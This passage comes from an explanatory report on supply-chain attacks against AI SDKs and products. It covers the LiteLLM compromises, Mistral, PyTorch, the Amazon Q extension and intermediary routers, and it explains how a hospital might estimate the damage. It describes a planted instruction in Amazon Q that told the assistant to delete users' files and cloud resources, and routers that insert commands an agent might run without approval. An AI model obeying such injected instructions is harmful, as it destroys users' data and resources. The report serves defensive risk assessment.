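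πp / (πp + (1 − π)α)

where π is the share of endpoints that serve a different model, p is the test's power and α is its false alarm rate.

| Endpoints that serve a different model | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|
| 1% | 16% |
| 5% | 50% |
| 10% | 68% |
| 30% | 89% |

If the hospital's provider fails this test, the chance that it is serving a different model is 16%. If it also fails a second, independent test with the same error rates, the chance rises to 78%. This assumes that false alarms happen at random. A missing space or a hidden system prompt could make an honest provider fail the same test every time, so the hospital should use a different kind of test the second time.

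Random error is unlikely to explain most of the 11 identification failures in *Real Money, Fake Models*. The researchers also tested LLMmap on endpoints they had set up themselves, and it wrongly flagged 3% of honest cases and missed 5% of substitutions. At a 3% false alarm rate, 24 honest endpoints would give 0.7 false alarms on average. But the test covered only three kinds of substitution, and LLMmap may make more errors with other closely related models, such as GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o.

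### Why the audits don't give a market-wide rate

Selecting services that customers already suspect can greatly inflate the mismatch rate an audit finds. Suppose again that 10 of 1,000 endpoints serve a different model, and that customers complain about five of those and 10 of the other 990. An auditor who tests only the 15 endpoints with complaints would find a mismatch in a third of them, although the rate across the market is 1%.

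Choosing popular services can bias the result in either direction. A popular service may be more careful because it has more to lose, or it may be popular because it saves money on the model and charges less. *Real Money, Fake Models* therefore applies its test results only to the three resellers it audited, not to the other 14 it identified. Zhang and colleagues cite a study of 428 API routers, so the wider market is much larger.

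The samples are also small. If the 24 reseller endpoints had been independent random draws, the 95% confidence interval for the failure rate would run from about 28% to 65%. The real uncertainty is greater because all 24 came from three companies, and endpoints at the same company probably share suppliers and software.

The share of endpoints that serve the wrong model can also differ from the share of answers that come from it. Suppose one endpoint always serves the right model and handles 90% of requests, while nine others serve the wrong model at least some of the time and handle the rest. Then 90% of the endpoints have a mismatch, but at most 10% of the answers come from the wrong model. To estimate how often customers get the wrong model, auditors would have to draw endpoints at random from a complete list, weight them by traffic and repeat the tests over time.

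## How have attackers replaced AI SDKs and products?

An attacker can replace the software around a model without changing the model itself. Suppose the hospital's discharge-letter app reaches its commercial model through LiteLLM, an open-source SDK and gateway that sends requests to more than 100 language models in a common format. Every prompt passes through LiteLLM, and so do the API keys, which are secret codes that let the hospital use its providers' services. An altered LiteLLM could copy the prompts and keys without changing the model's answers.

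Attackers can take over six different things, and each leaves at least one common check passing.

| What the attacker takes over | Check that still passes | Why it passes |
|---|---|---|
| A maintainer's account | The registry's login check and the file's hash | The credentials are genuine, and the registry computes the hash from the attacker's file |
| The build system | The publisher's signature, and sometimes the record of how the software was built | The publisher's own system builds and signs the altered package |
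| A package name | Any comparison of the download with the registry | The registry delivers exactly what the attacker uploaded under that name |
| An update channel | The check that the update comes from the right publisher | It does come from the right publisher |
| A model repository name | The check that the download address is the approved one | The address is the same, but someone else now owns it |
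| An intermediary between app and model | Tests of the model's answers | The genuine model still answers, and the intermediary passes its answers on |

Developers can pin an SDK by naming one exact version in the installation instructions, preferably with a hash of that version recorded when they tested it. Without pinning, the installer usually fetches the newest version, even if an attacker uploaded it.

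### LiteLLM in March 2026: a stolen publishing token

According to Help Net Security's *153GB of stolen credentials surface after LiteLLM supply chain attack* (2026), the first attack on LiteLLM began when a criminal group called TeamPCP used stolen credentials to publish an altered version of Trivy, a security tool that scans software for known weaknesses. LiteLLM's build system installed Trivy automatically, which gave the group access to the tokens that authorise uploads to PyPI.

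| Date and time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 March | TeamPCP publishes the altered Trivy |
| 24 March, 10:39 | LiteLLM 1.82.7 appears on PyPI, by LiteLLM's account, and 1.82.8 follows soon after |
| 1 hour 19 minutes after the upload, by PyPI's count | A user sends PyPI the first report |
| 2 hours 32 minutes after the upload, by PyPI's count | PyPI quarantines the package, so nobody else can install it |
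| 24 March, by 16:00 | PyPI and LiteLLM delete both versions |
| 30 March | LiteLLM announces a clean version, 1.83.0 |
| August | Security companies describe an archive of the stolen data |

LiteLLM and PyPI disagree about how long the packages were available. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) says about 40 minutes, and the company's chief executive and technical chief repeat this figure in *Security Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026). PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives 2 hours 32 minutes and more than 119,000 downloads.

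The download count supports PyPI's figure of 152 minutes. Over that time, 119,000 downloads come to about 780 a minute. PyPI puts the normal rate for all versions of LiteLLM at about 1,700 a minute, so just under half of installations would have fetched a malicious version. This agrees with PyPI's estimate that 40% to 50% of installations were unpinned. Over 40 minutes, the same number of downloads would come to almost 3,000 a minute, well above the normal rate for all versions.

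It is less clear whether the start or the end time in LiteLLM's account is wrong. LiteLLM lists anyone who installed the package between 10:39 and 16:00 as possibly affected, but the search scripts on the same page cover 08:00 to 12:44. A hospital looking for the malicious versions in its records should therefore search the whole day.

The attackers uploaded the packages directly to PyPI, bypassing LiteLLM's normal release process. PyPI accepted them because the token was genuine. ITPro's *LiteLLM PyPI compromise* reports that the malicious code was in the PyPI packages but not in the project's repository on GitHub, where its developers keep their code, so reviewing the repository wouldn't have revealed it. Comparing the packages with the repository would have exposed the difference, and checking GitHub for a matching release would have shown that there was none.

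Pinning protected the large group of users who ran LiteLLM's official Docker image, a ready-made bundle of the gateway and everything it needs. The image used pinned versions, so it did not contain the malicious packages. But a hospital that had never chosen LiteLLM could still have installed those packages, because some other AI tools that include LiteLLM fetched its newest version.

A crash exposed the attack. The Decoder's *Popular AI proxy LiteLLM got hacked with malware* (2026) reports that the package crashed inside Cursor, a code editor, and that Callum McMahon of Futuresearch found the malicious code. Willison (2026) describes how McMahon used Anthropic's Claude to confirm the finding on a fresh download in an isolated environment. Claude also suggested PyPI's security address for the report. PyPI received 13 user reports in all. Without the crash, the malware might have stayed available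 for longer.

### How much harm did the March attack do?

Malicious versions of LiteLLM stole passwords, keys and other credentials from the machines that ran them. *Three's a Crowd* (2026), by the cloud security company Wiz, found LiteLLM in 36% of the cloud environments in its data. The attack could have reached any of these environments, but the figure doesn't measure how many installed a malicious version.

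Better evidence came in August, when the security company Hudson Rock analysed a 153-gigabyte archive of 433,909 stolen files. It linked 118,829 of them, all copied from automated build machines, to 2,488 corporate domains. Another company, CloudSEK, counted nearly 2,500 exposed organisations but stressed that exposure does not confirm a breach. The security researcher Kevin Beaumont said he had confirmed with several victims that the data was real.

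The archive therefore confirms theft on a large scale, but it doesn't show how many thieves used the credentials or how many companies changed them first. The number of files also doesn't give the number of victims, because one company can account for thousands of files and many files have no identifiable owner. A name in a file can also point to the wrong company. Help Net Security describes one dump that contained an email address from the broadcaster SiriusXM but came from its subsidiary AdsWizz.

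### LiteLLM in October 2026: a key nobody revoked

LiteLLM rebuilt its release process after March. According to IT-Administrator's *LiteLLM*, a German report on the second attack, the project signed its Docker images, released software from a private repository and used Trusted Publishers, PyPI's system of short-lived upload credentials. Only an account tied to one laptop in the office could publish a release. An old, stolen PyPI token was no longer enough to upload a package.

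The second attacker took over the release process. The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026) gives the timeline from LiteLLM's root-cause analysis of 23 October.

| Date and time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 May | A LiteLLM developer accidentally publishes the master key to an internal tool for running AI agents. The team removes the file and marks the key for revocation, but never revokes it |
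| 10 October | An attacker uses the key and finds a GitHub token that belongs to the organisation's owner. It gives access to every repository, and the attacker uses it to steal two engineers' tokens |
| Week of 19 October | LiteLLM temporarily lets any two engineers start and approve a release, so that it can publish fixes faster |
| 21 October, 10:08 to 11:08 | The attacker changes the release process to take its source code from a lookalike repository |
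| 11:39 | Version 1.107.0 appears on PyPI |
| 11:46 | Altered Docker images appear |
| 11:53 | The attacker starts deleting the records of the release |
| 12:06 | Lidor Machluf of the security company Upwind reports the attack |
| 13:23 | PyPI quarantines the package |
| 14:20 | LiteLLM finishes removing or correcting the Docker images |

The key worked for 136 days before the attacker used it, and the attacker then had access for another 11 days before publishing anything. Revoking the key in May would have blocked this route. The rule that two people must approve a release failed because the attacker held both people's tokens.

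Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026) reports LiteLLM's first theory, that the attacker had found engineers' tokens in the logs of an exposed server. LiteLLM published the root-cause analysis, which gave a different cause, a day after that report.

The signature check passed because LiteLLM's own system had signed the altered software. But the build records for the Docker image listed the source as "Berri-AI/litellm", while the real repository is "BerriAI/litellm". A person might easily have missed the extra hyphen, but a checker that compared the full name with a stored value would have rejected the image.

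Comparing the LiteLLM package with its public source code would again have revealed the tampering. ITmedia's *Pythonを起動するだけで認証情報が盗まれる LiteLLMに混入した悪性コードの正体* (2026) reports that the security company GMO Flatt Security found three files in the PyPI package that were missing from the code on GitHub.

Using the official Docker image was safe in March, but in October two of its labels, "latest" and "main-stable", pointed to the altered image for up to 2 hours 34 minutes. That was 50 minutes longer than the package was available on PyPI. A hospital that had pinned an earlier image or used LiteLLM's private registry for paying customers would have avoided the altered image.

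Outsiders first reported the second attack 27 minutes after the upload, compared with 79 minutes in March. PyPI quarantined the package 77 minutes after that report, compared with 72 minutes in March.

*Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026) cites Wiz's count of about 49,000 downloads of the malicious version. *How one unrevoked key let attackers poison LiteLLM* (The Vanguard USA, 2026) traces that count to ClickPy, a public service that analyses PyPI's download data. The malicious version was on PyPI for 104 minutes, so it was downloaded about 470 times a minute. If LiteLLM has 23 million downloads a week, as the security company Socket reports, roughly one download in five during that time was of the malicious version, compared with nearly half in the first attack in March. The share may have fallen because more users pinned their versions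 after the first attack, but the two estimates may not count downloads in the same way.

Neither count measures the number of victims. A build machine may download the same package hundreds of times a day, while a single download copied into a company's internal image may reach hundreds of machines. The malware also ran when an affected machine used Python for something else, so installing LiteLLM could do harm even if nobody used it.

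Wiz saw the attacker testing stolen Amazon cloud credentials, including whether they gave access to AI models, within about four and a half hours of the upload (according to Martin) or of the data theft (according to Help Net Security). Wiz links the tests to "LLMjacking", in which criminals run AI models on a victim's account at the victim's expense. In a few cases, the attacker then listed the account's users and access keys.

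That is confirmed misuse, although by 26 October no affected organisation had publicly confirmed a breach. Other harm is only suspected. For example, the malware tried to copy the AI providers' keys that LiteLLM gateways keep in their databases, but Socket's researchers caution that this shows what the attackers wanted and doesn't prove they succeeded anywhere.

### When the build record is genuine

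Unlike the lookalike name used in October, an attack in May 2026 left no trace in the build records. It affected the official SDKs of Mistral AI, a French model developer.

The attack started with TanStack, a widely used set of tools for building websites. Journal du Net's *Supply chain attack* (2026) reports that TeamPCP exploited three weaknesses in TanStack's automated build to publish 84 malicious versions of 42 packages. The group stole no npm token and didn't edit the official release process. The packages had valid SLSA build records because TanStack's own system had built them. Journal du Net calls this the first documented case of a malicious npm package with such a record. IlSoftware.it's *Attacco malware all'AI Mistral, 170 librerie compromesse* makes the same claim but adds "if confirmed".

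The malware then spread by stealing credentials from developers who installed the packages, including one who worked at Mistral. On 12 May, for 3 hours 8 minutes, anyone who installed the newest version of Mistral's SDK could receive an altered one. The attackers replaced nine versions across three npm packages and one version on PyPI. Mistral says the malware in the npm packages couldn't run because a file was missing, but the PyPI version worked. The campaign affected more than 170 packages, including some from Guardrails AI, which makes tools for checking language models' answers.

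Mistral never officially released version 2.4.6, so a user could have found the problem by comparing the PyPI version with Mistral's list of releases.

Mistral confirmed part of the harm to itself in a statement quoted in TechRadar's *Hackers threaten to leak Mistral files online*. It said the attackers had broken into a code management system and contaminated some SDK packages, but had not reached its hosted services, its users' data or its research environments. TeamPCP claimed to have stolen 450 repositories and offered them for sale for up to $25,000. When code appeared for sale in September, Mistral denied a new breach, and Amir (2026) points out in *Mistral denies a fresh security breach* that the code looked much like the material from May.

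Attackers had already exploited an AI library's build system in December 2024, when they put a cryptocurrency miner into two versions of Ultralytics, a popular image-recognition library. The library's automated build published them with the short-lived credentials that PyPI recommends, so PyPI accepted them. Users noticed that the package didn't match the code on GitHub. A couple of days later, the attackers published two more versions with an older token that nobody had revoked, the same kind of oversight that led to the October attack on LiteLLM.

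Another 2026 case involved software that gives AI agents a memory. In September, Zanki (2026) reported in *MemTensor npm and PyPI Packages Compromised in Credential-Stealing Supply Chain Attack* that malicious versions of MemTensor's npm and PyPI packages stole developers' secrets.

### Misleading names

An attacker who can't get into a genuine project can publish something under a name that users or their software will trust. This happened to PyTorch, a widely used library for building AI models, in December 2022. Its daily test version needed a package called torchtriton, which PyTorch kept in its own registry. An outsider uploaded a different package with the same name to PyPI, and the installer downloaded PyPI's copy instead. Between 25 and 30 December, people who followed PyTorch's instructions could install malware that copied private keys and other files. The stable version of PyTorch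 was not affected.

In May 2025, the security company ReversingLabs found three packages on PyPI that posed as SDKs for Alibaba's AI services. They had no useful functions, and their malicious code was inside a model file. Some model formats can hold code as well as weights, and many security scanners at the time checked a package's code but not its models. The packages had about 1,600 downloads in less than a day.

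A month later, researchers at JFrog described a malicious package called "Chimera-Sandbox Extensions". It targeted developers who use the Chimera tool to build AI applications, according to SC Media's *PyPI repositories targeted by malicious 'Chimera-Sandbox Extensions'*. In both cases, the user had asked for the wrong package, so the hash of the download matched the registry's value.

An attacker can also take over the name a model is published under. On Hugging Face, a model's address combines its owner's name with the model's name. Researchers at Palo Alto Networks showed in 2025 that after some owners deleted their accounts, another person could register the old name and publish a different model at the same address. Software that downloaded the model by name alone would then receive the new one. This was a demonstration, not a real attack. Checking the downloaded files against a stored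 hash of the approved ones would have exposed the change.

### A genuine update with an unwanted instruction

In July 2025, an intruder added text to the source code of Amazon Q Developer, an AI programming assistant that runs as a code editor extension. The text instructed the assistant to delete the user's files and cloud resources. Amazon published the text in version 1.84.0 through the official extension store.

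Amazon published the update itself, so editors that update their extensions automatically would have installed it. A malware scanner would have had little to detect, because the dangerous part was an instruction in ordinary English. Amazon said that an error in the added code stopped it from working and that no customer's resources were affected. The extension had nearly a million installs, so a working version of the code could have done a great deal of damage.

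### Intermediaries that copy or change the traffic

The hospital can unknowingly choose a dishonest intermediary, or an attacker can redirect traffic from an honest one. Encryption protects the data only as far as the intermediary, which can read everything.

A flaw in LangSmith, a platform for testing applications that use language models, let anyone share an AI agent on its public hub that was preset to reach the model through their own server (The Hacker News, *LangSmith Bug Could Expose OpenAI Keys and User Data via Malicious Agents*, 2025). A user who tried the agent would send prompts, documents and sometimes an OpenAI key through that server. If the server forwarded each request to the right model, the answers would look normal. The security company Noma reported the flaw on 29 October 2024, and the platform's developer fixed it eight days later and added a warning for users who copy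 such an agent.

LiteLLM had a similar weakness. Cybernews' *Hackers could steal OpenAI, Anthropic keys through LiteLLM bugs* describes two flaws that Check Point found. One let an attacker redirect a gateway's requests to another server and capture the providers' keys. The other let someone with the lowest level of access take over the gateway. Version 1.83.9 fixed both. The reports on LangSmith and LiteLLM describe what attackers could have done, and neither identifies a victim.

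The study of 428 API routers that Zhang and colleagues cite found some direct evidence of dishonest intermediaries. Nine routers inserted malicious code into answers, and at 17, someone accessed cloud credentials that the researchers had planted as bait. These are 2% and 4% of the sample, but the rates probably don't apply to established companies, because 400 of the routers were free services collected from public forums. An inserted command can be more dangerous than a wrong answer if an AI agent runs it without human approval.

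### The main attacks compared

The table leaves out flaws and demonstrations with no known victims. Harm counts as confirmed if the publisher, a victim or an investigator observed it. The next column lists attackers' claims and harm that is possible given the evidence but not established.

| Date | Component | Route | Exposure window | Reach | Confirmed harm | Suspected or claimed harm | How discovered |
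|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | PyTorch test version | Package name | About 5 days | More than 2,300 downloads | Malware copied files and keys | Later use of the keys | PyTorch's developers learned of it on 30 December |
| December 2024 | Ultralytics | Build system, then an old token | About 12 hours for the first version | Users of four versions | Cryptocurrency mining on users' machines | Theft of the project's own secrets | Users saw that package and source code differed |
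| May 2025 | Fake Alibaba SDKs | Package name | Less than a day | About 1,600 downloads | Malicious packages reached users | Theft of developers' details | ReversingLabs found them |
| July 2025 | Amazon Q extension | Source code, then the update channel | About a week | Nearly 1 million installs of all versions | None, according to Amazon | Deletion of files, had the code worked | Security researchers reported it |
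| March 2026 | LiteLLM 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 | Stolen publishing token | 2 hours 32 minutes (PyPI) or about 40 minutes (LiteLLM) | More than 119,000 downloads | Stolen credentials linked to 2,488 corporate domains | Break-ins using those credentials | A crash in a code editor |
| May 2026 | Mistral AI's SDKs | A developer's infected computer | 3 hours 8 minutes | Ten versions on two registries | Break-in to a code management system | Theft of 450 repositories, as the attackers claim | Microsoft confirmed it, but the first report is unclear |
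| October 2026 | LiteLLM 1.107.0 | Build system, through an unrevoked key | 1 hour 44 minutes on PyPI, up to 2 hours 34 minutes for Docker images | About 49,000 PyPI downloads | The attacker tested stolen cloud credentials and explored a few accounts | AI use at victims' expense, theft of providers' keys | An Upwind researcher reported it after 27 minutes |

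## How can the damage from a replacement be estimated?

The damage depends first on what the replaced part can access. The table shows what a layer of the hospital's X-ray system could do if an attacker replaced only that layer. Confidentiality means only the right people can read the data, integrity means nobody has altered it, and availability means the system works when staff need it.

| Replaced layer | Confidentiality | Integrity | Availability | Physical safety |
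|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Reveals little beyond what its answers contain | Changes scores or text | Can return useless answers | Causes harm if someone acts on a wrong answer |
| SDK | Reads prompts, answers and any secret that the host program can read | Changes inputs and answers, and falsifies the model check | Can crash the host program or delete its files | As for the model, plus any equipment that the host program controls |
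| Product | Reads everything that the user enters or the device records | Changes everything on the screen, including warnings and test results | Can stop working or refuse updates | Can operate the device directly |

The first row assumes that the model file contains only numbers, since some formats can also hold code. A replacement classifier of that kind can mark an urgent scan as routine, but it can't send the scan to anyone. A language model with access to tools can cause wider damage, because the software around it may search records or send messages based on its output.

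An SDK runs inside the program that loads it and has the same permissions. If the X-ray viewer can read patients' records, write to the results database and connect to other computers, so can any SDK inside it. A replacement SDK can also load a different classifier and still return the approved one's hash, so the program that checks the model has to run outside the viewer.

Malware can sometimes gain more rights than its host program has. According to GitGuardian's *Inside the LiteLLM hack* (2026), the malware in the March attack gained full administrator rights on the build machines it infected. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM PyPI packages compromised in expanding TeamPCP supply chain attacks* reports that the criminal group behind that attack also used a program that wiped machines in Iran. The damage from one campaign can therefore vary, with most victims having their passwords stolen and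 a few having their computers wiped.

When a product is replaced, the user has nothing genuine left to compare. A fake viewer can display "model verified" above a false score. The viewer doesn't control any machinery, but a replaced program in an infusion pump, which delivers drugs into a vein, could change the dose.

### An assessment in five steps

The hospital can estimate the damage before anything happens. The table gives an invented assessment of the LiteLLM gateway behind its discharge-letter app.

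| Step | What the hospital finds |
|---|---|
| 1. List direct and indirect dependants | The app, a research tool that installs LiteLLM without mentioning it, and the machine that builds both |
| 2. List permissions and secrets | Keys for two AI providers, a database password, and read access to 40,000 patient records |
| 3. Estimate exposed installations | Three of 11 machines install the newest version automatically |
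| 4. Set out the consequences | Copied letters, AI use at the hospital's expense, altered letters |
| 5. Judge time to detection and reversibility | A few days to notice an unusual bill and perhaps weeks to notice altered letters. The hospital can change its keys but can't take back copied records |

The first step is easier with a software bill of materials (SBOM), a list of the components in a program with their versions and usually their hashes. An AI bill of materials adds the models, adapters and datasets. SPDX and CycloneDX, the two most common formats, have fields for both kinds of list. With these lists, the hospital can search all its programs for LiteLLM 1.107.0 in minutes instead of asking every team.

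A bill of materials lists the components that a program's builder recorded. If the program fetches the newest SDK during installation, the listed version may no longer be running anywhere. An attacker who controls the build can also leave the malicious component off the list. The hospital should therefore compare the lists with the software on its machines. It also has to record permissions and secrets separately, because the lists don't include them.

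Programs that depend on an SDK indirectly can far outnumber those that anyone deliberately connected to it. FutureSearch's *LiteLLM Hack* counted 2,337 packages on PyPI that require LiteLLM, and 2,054 of them (88%) would have accepted the malicious versions in March. The count leaves out packages that depend on LiteLLM only through one of those 2,337. A developer can use a lock file to freeze the versions in their own builds, but this doesn't protect people who install the developer's published package, because their installers choose a LiteLLM version afresh.

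For the second step, the hospital has to look beyond the AI provider keys in the gateway. The October malware also searched infected machines for saved browser logins, command history, and the login files of AI tools such as Codex and Claude, according to Help Net Security. For each secret, the hospital should note what it opens, when it expires and how much money someone could spend with it. A security specialist quoted by Business Standard warns that developers' accounts can have high spending limits and permission to create new keys. An attacker who has created a second key may still have access after the hospital cancels the first.

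The third step depends on how often each machine installs software. If a machine fetches the newest version at a random moment once every T minutes, and a malicious version is available for w minutes, the machine's chance of fetching it is w/T, capped at 1. According to PyPI, the malicious versions of LiteLLM were available for 152 minutes in March and 104 minutes in October.

| How often the machine installs the newest version | Chance in March | Chance in October | Chance of at least one |
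|---|---|---|---|
| Once a week | 1.5% | 1.0% | 2.5% |
| Once a day | 10.6% | 7.2% | 17% |
| Once an hour | 100% | 100% | 100% |

A machine with a pinned version would not have been exposed through this route. The assumption of random timing is a poor one if most builds run during office hours. A hospital with build records can check whether any installation fell within the window.

In the fourth step, the assessors have to trace the consequences beyond the replaced part. *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, by Neumann and Singh, gives a hypothetical example of a company's mental-health chatbot. An employee writes that they feel overwhelmed. One component adds their recent messages about deadlines, another classes the case as a crisis, and the company ends up with a formal report about a moment of stress. No component has to fail completely for this to happen. At the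 hospital, a replaced SDK might change one dose in a discharge letter. The family doctor could then copy that dose into a prescription, and the pharmacy could dispense it.

The fifth step needs a separate answer for each consequence. Misuse of a stolen AI key can go unnoticed because each request looks legitimate by itself. Business Standard (2026) lists signs that show up across a group of requests, such as a sudden increase, an unusual model or activity at night. A company that treats AI use only as a finance matter may not see these signs until the bill arrives. GitGuardian suggests planting fake credentials on machines to alert the owner as soon as somebody tries them.

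A change that looks reversible may not be reversible. After an earlier theft, Aqua, the developer of the Trivy scanner, replaced its credentials over several days instead of all at once. According to Help Net Security, the company said the attacker could have used a still-valid token to steal the new credentials. The attack on Trivy followed on 19 March and led to the first LiteLLM attack.

### Rating the consequences

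Several existing methods help with the fourth step, although none was designed for a replaced AI component.

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) gives a software flaw a score from 0 to 10. In version 3.1, which many databases still use, the assessor rates the loss of confidentiality (C), integrity (I) and availability (A) as 0.56 for high, 0.22 for low or 0 for none. If the damage stays within the affected component, the score's impact part is

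6.42 × [1 − (1 − C)(1 − I)(1 − A)]

Three high ratings give 5.87. A flaw that anyone can exploit over a network, without a password or a user's help, adds 3.89 for ease of attack. The total, rounded up to one decimal place, is 9.8. If the flaw exposes data but changes nothing, the total is 7.5.

CVSS gives technical teams a common vocabulary and a quick way to decide what to fix first. But it describes a flaw that someone might exploit, whereas a replaced SDK already contains working malicious code. The score also doesn't reflect how many machines run the software. An empty test computer and a gateway with 40,000 patient records get the same base score, although the hospital can adjust it for the importance of each system. Version 4.0, released in 2023, rates damage to connected systems separately and adds an optional rating for human safety.

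The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) advises organisations to consider their suppliers, essential services and individual systems together in its guidance on supply-chain risk, Special Publication 800-161. In a criticality analysis, the hospital starts with a service, such as reading urgent scans first, and works down to the components that the service can't do without. This can show that an obscure image-preparation library matters more than the hospital's website. The guidance doesn't include a formula for estimating the number of wrong answers or the cost of a theft, so two teams can reach different ratings from the same facts.

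Car makers use a method from the standard ISO/SAE 21434 to rate each damaging event's effects on safety, finances, operation and privacy as negligible, moderate, major or severe. The hospital could use the same scales to rate effects on its patients and itself. The ratings below are illustrative.

| Event | Safety | Financial | Operational | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone runs AI models on a stolen key | Negligible | Major | Moderate, if the provider blocks the account | Negligible, unless the key opens stored data |
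| An SDK copies discharge letters | Negligible | Major | Negligible | Severe |
| A viewer marks urgent scans as routine | Severe | Major | Moderate | Negligible |

With separate scales, a severe loss of privacy isn't hidden by averaging it with a negligible risk of injury. But the vehicle standard rates the harm to a road user, so the rating can be the same whether one person is injured or a thousand. The hospital should therefore record the number of people affected alongside the ratings.

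### How many systems exposed their secrets?

The October attack on LiteLLM shows how uncertain a damage estimate can be. Martin reports about 49,000 downloads of the malicious version. An assessor can estimate how many systems exposed cloud credentials by multiplying the downloads by the share that came from distinct live systems, then by the share of those systems that held cloud credentials.

| | Low | Middle | High |
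|---|---|---|---|
| Downloads (reported) | 49,000 | 49,000 | 49,000 |
| Distinct live systems (assumption) | 5% | 20% | 50% |
| Share of those with cloud credentials (assumption) | 10% | 30% | 50% |
| Exposed systems | 245 | 2,940 | 12,250 |

The high estimate is 50 times the low one. The first assumption accounts for a factor of ten and the second for a factor of five, so an assessor with limited time should look for better data on distinct systems. Reporting only the middle figure would make the estimate look more precise than it is, because both percentages are guesses.

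Download counts can overstate the number of victims. Build machines fetch the same package repeatedly, and security companies and mirror sites, which keep copies of a registry, download packages without using them. Even an installation may do no harm. FutureSearch found that 14,532 of the 46,996 March downloads it counted (31%) were of version 1.82.7, whose malicious code ran only if a program loaded LiteLLM's gateway. Developers who used only that version's SDK were unaffected.

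Version 1.82.8 was more dangerous because its code ran whenever Python started, including during installation. FutureSearch counts each of the 23,142 installations of this version with pip, Python's standard installer, as an environment in which the malware ran. That is reasonable if a temporary environment on a build machine counts as a separate environment. The figure is not a count of affected machines or companies.

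Download counts can also give too low an estimate. The October count leaves out the altered Docker images and any copies that companies made of a single download, so the true figure could be higher than the high estimate in the table.

Sources can disagree even on the number of downloads, which is the starting point for an estimate. FutureSearch counted 46,996 downloads over 46 minutes, which it took to be the whole exposure window in March. PyPI counted more than 119,000 over 152 minutes. With the same assumptions about users, an estimate based on PyPI's figure would be about 2.5 times as high.

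### A comparison with the stolen files

The archive of files stolen in March provides a rough check on a damage estimate. Hudson Rock's *Largest AI Supply Chain Breach of 2026* (2026) reports an average of 48 files per corporate domain, among files with an identified owner. Samsung's 17 files together exposed hundreds of passwords, tokens and similar items.

If 119,000 downloads led to 2,488 identifiable organisations, every 100 downloads led to about 2.1. At the same rate, October's 49,000 downloads would lead to about 1,000 organisations. This assumes that both attacks reached similar users, that both versions of the malware worked equally well, and that investigators could identify the same share of victims. The result is compatible with the middle estimate of 2,940 systems, because one organisation can have several. It doesn't confirm that estimate, because an average of one or ten systems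 per organisation would be equally plausible.

The count of organisations is probably too low because many files have no identifiable owner, although some of the named companies may not have been broken into. GitGuardian points out that nobody can warn the unidentified owners.

The same archive can seem much larger if its files are described as pipelines. Hudson Rock counts 433,909 files, whereas CloudSEK (2026) refers to about 434,000 automated software-development pipelines. If every file came from a separate pipeline, there would have been more than three pipelines for every download that PyPI counted. That could happen if companies reused downloads, but one pipeline may also have left several files, so "files" is the safer description.

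The hospital can assess its own exposure from its records, without these percentages. If three of its machines installed the malicious version and two of those held cloud credentials, then two machines exposed cloud credentials to it. The estimate for all users is more useful to the SDK's publisher, a regulator or an insurer.

### What has stolen AI access cost?

Thieves can use an AI provider's key themselves or sell access to it. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes resellers called transfer stations, which pass their customers' requests through stolen accounts at a discount. The provider bills the account's owner for these requests. A transfer station can make tens of millions of requests a day and run up hundreds of thousands of dollars in fees, or roughly one cent per request.

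Documented losses vary widely. In cases Unit 42 handled, thieves connected exposed credentials to a transfer station within minutes and ran up nearly $1 million in charges before anyone stopped them. Okta's *Signing in without actually signing in* lists three losses: nearly $1 million at one organisation, $600,000 in AI credits at a company that tests AI, and a $25,000 bill for a software architect. The two reports of nearly $1 million may describe the same case, so an assessor shouldn't count them twice. Business Standard writes that Unit 42 found losses of "millions of dollars", which is more than Unit 42's own text supports.

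These cases show how much a theft can cost, but they don't show the typical loss, because small losses, such as $40 from a stolen key, rarely make the news. Okta's three losses average about $540,000. Multiplying that average by the 2,940 exposed systems would give a meaningless total of $1.6 billion. That total would be correct only if thieves used the credentials from every system, every credential gave access to AI models, and ordinary losses were as large as the ones security companies choose to publish.

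The size of the resale market can't be used to count thefts, because some sellers don't need a stolen key. According to Okta's *Inside the underground market for AI access*, they rely on free credits and start-up discounts from cloud providers, though this may break the providers' rules.

For its own budget, the hospital can use a simpler calculation:

loss = spending per hour × hours until someone stops it

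If the provider promptly enforces a spending limit on the account, the loss can't exceed that limit. Suppose a thief spends £400 an hour from 6 p.m. on Friday until an administrator notices at 6 a.m. on Monday. The loss would be £24,000 without a limit and £2,000 with a limit of £2,000.

An organization may have little time to prevent the first misuse. For *LLMjacking in the Wild*, the security company Entro deliberately leaked cloud keys in public places where automated searches could find them. Strangers tried the keys after 17 minutes on average, and after nine minutes at the fastest. In October's LiteLLM attack, the thief took up to about four and a half hours to start testing stolen credentials. A hospital that takes a day to react would be too late to prevent the first misuse in either case, although it could still limit the bill.

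The bill also leaves out harm to other people. Fadilpašić (2026), in *An AI-assisted hacking campaign stole over 50,000 logins from 19,000 servers*, describes a ten-day campaign that its victims mostly paid for, so stolen accounts can help fund further thefts. The number of exposed secrets is also usually higher than the number of exposed systems. This campaign took an average of at least 2.6 logins per server.

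### How many decisions would be wrong?

A replacement can also do harm without stealing anything. Suppose a group of hospitals uses the same X-ray viewer for 2,000 scans a day, and an attacker replaces it with one that makes more mistakes. The number of extra errors is

scans per day × days until detection × increase in the error rate

With detection after 14 days and an increase of 2 percentage points, the result is 2,000 × 14 × 0.02 = 560 extra errors.

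| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scans per day (assumption) | 2,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Days until detection (assumption) | 3 | 14 | 30 |
| Increase in error rate (assumption) | 1 point | 2 points | 5 points |
| Extra errors | 60 | 560 | 3,000 |

A two-point fall in accuracy, from 95% to 93%, is small compared with the losses of 40 points or more that the reseller audit found on medical and legal questions. But a small loss can do more damage if it lasts longer. Staff would probably notice a 40-point loss on the first day, but they could mistake a two-point loss for normal weekly variation.

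The average also doesn't show which patients are affected by the errors. Suppose 5% of the scans are urgent, which makes 1,400 in 14 days. If the extra errors affect urgent and routine scans equally, the viewer wrongly marks another 28 urgent scans as routine and another 532 routine scans as urgent. But an attacker who targets urgent scans could produce the same total by marking 560 of them as routine, which is 40% of the urgent scans and 20 times as many as when the errors are spread equally.

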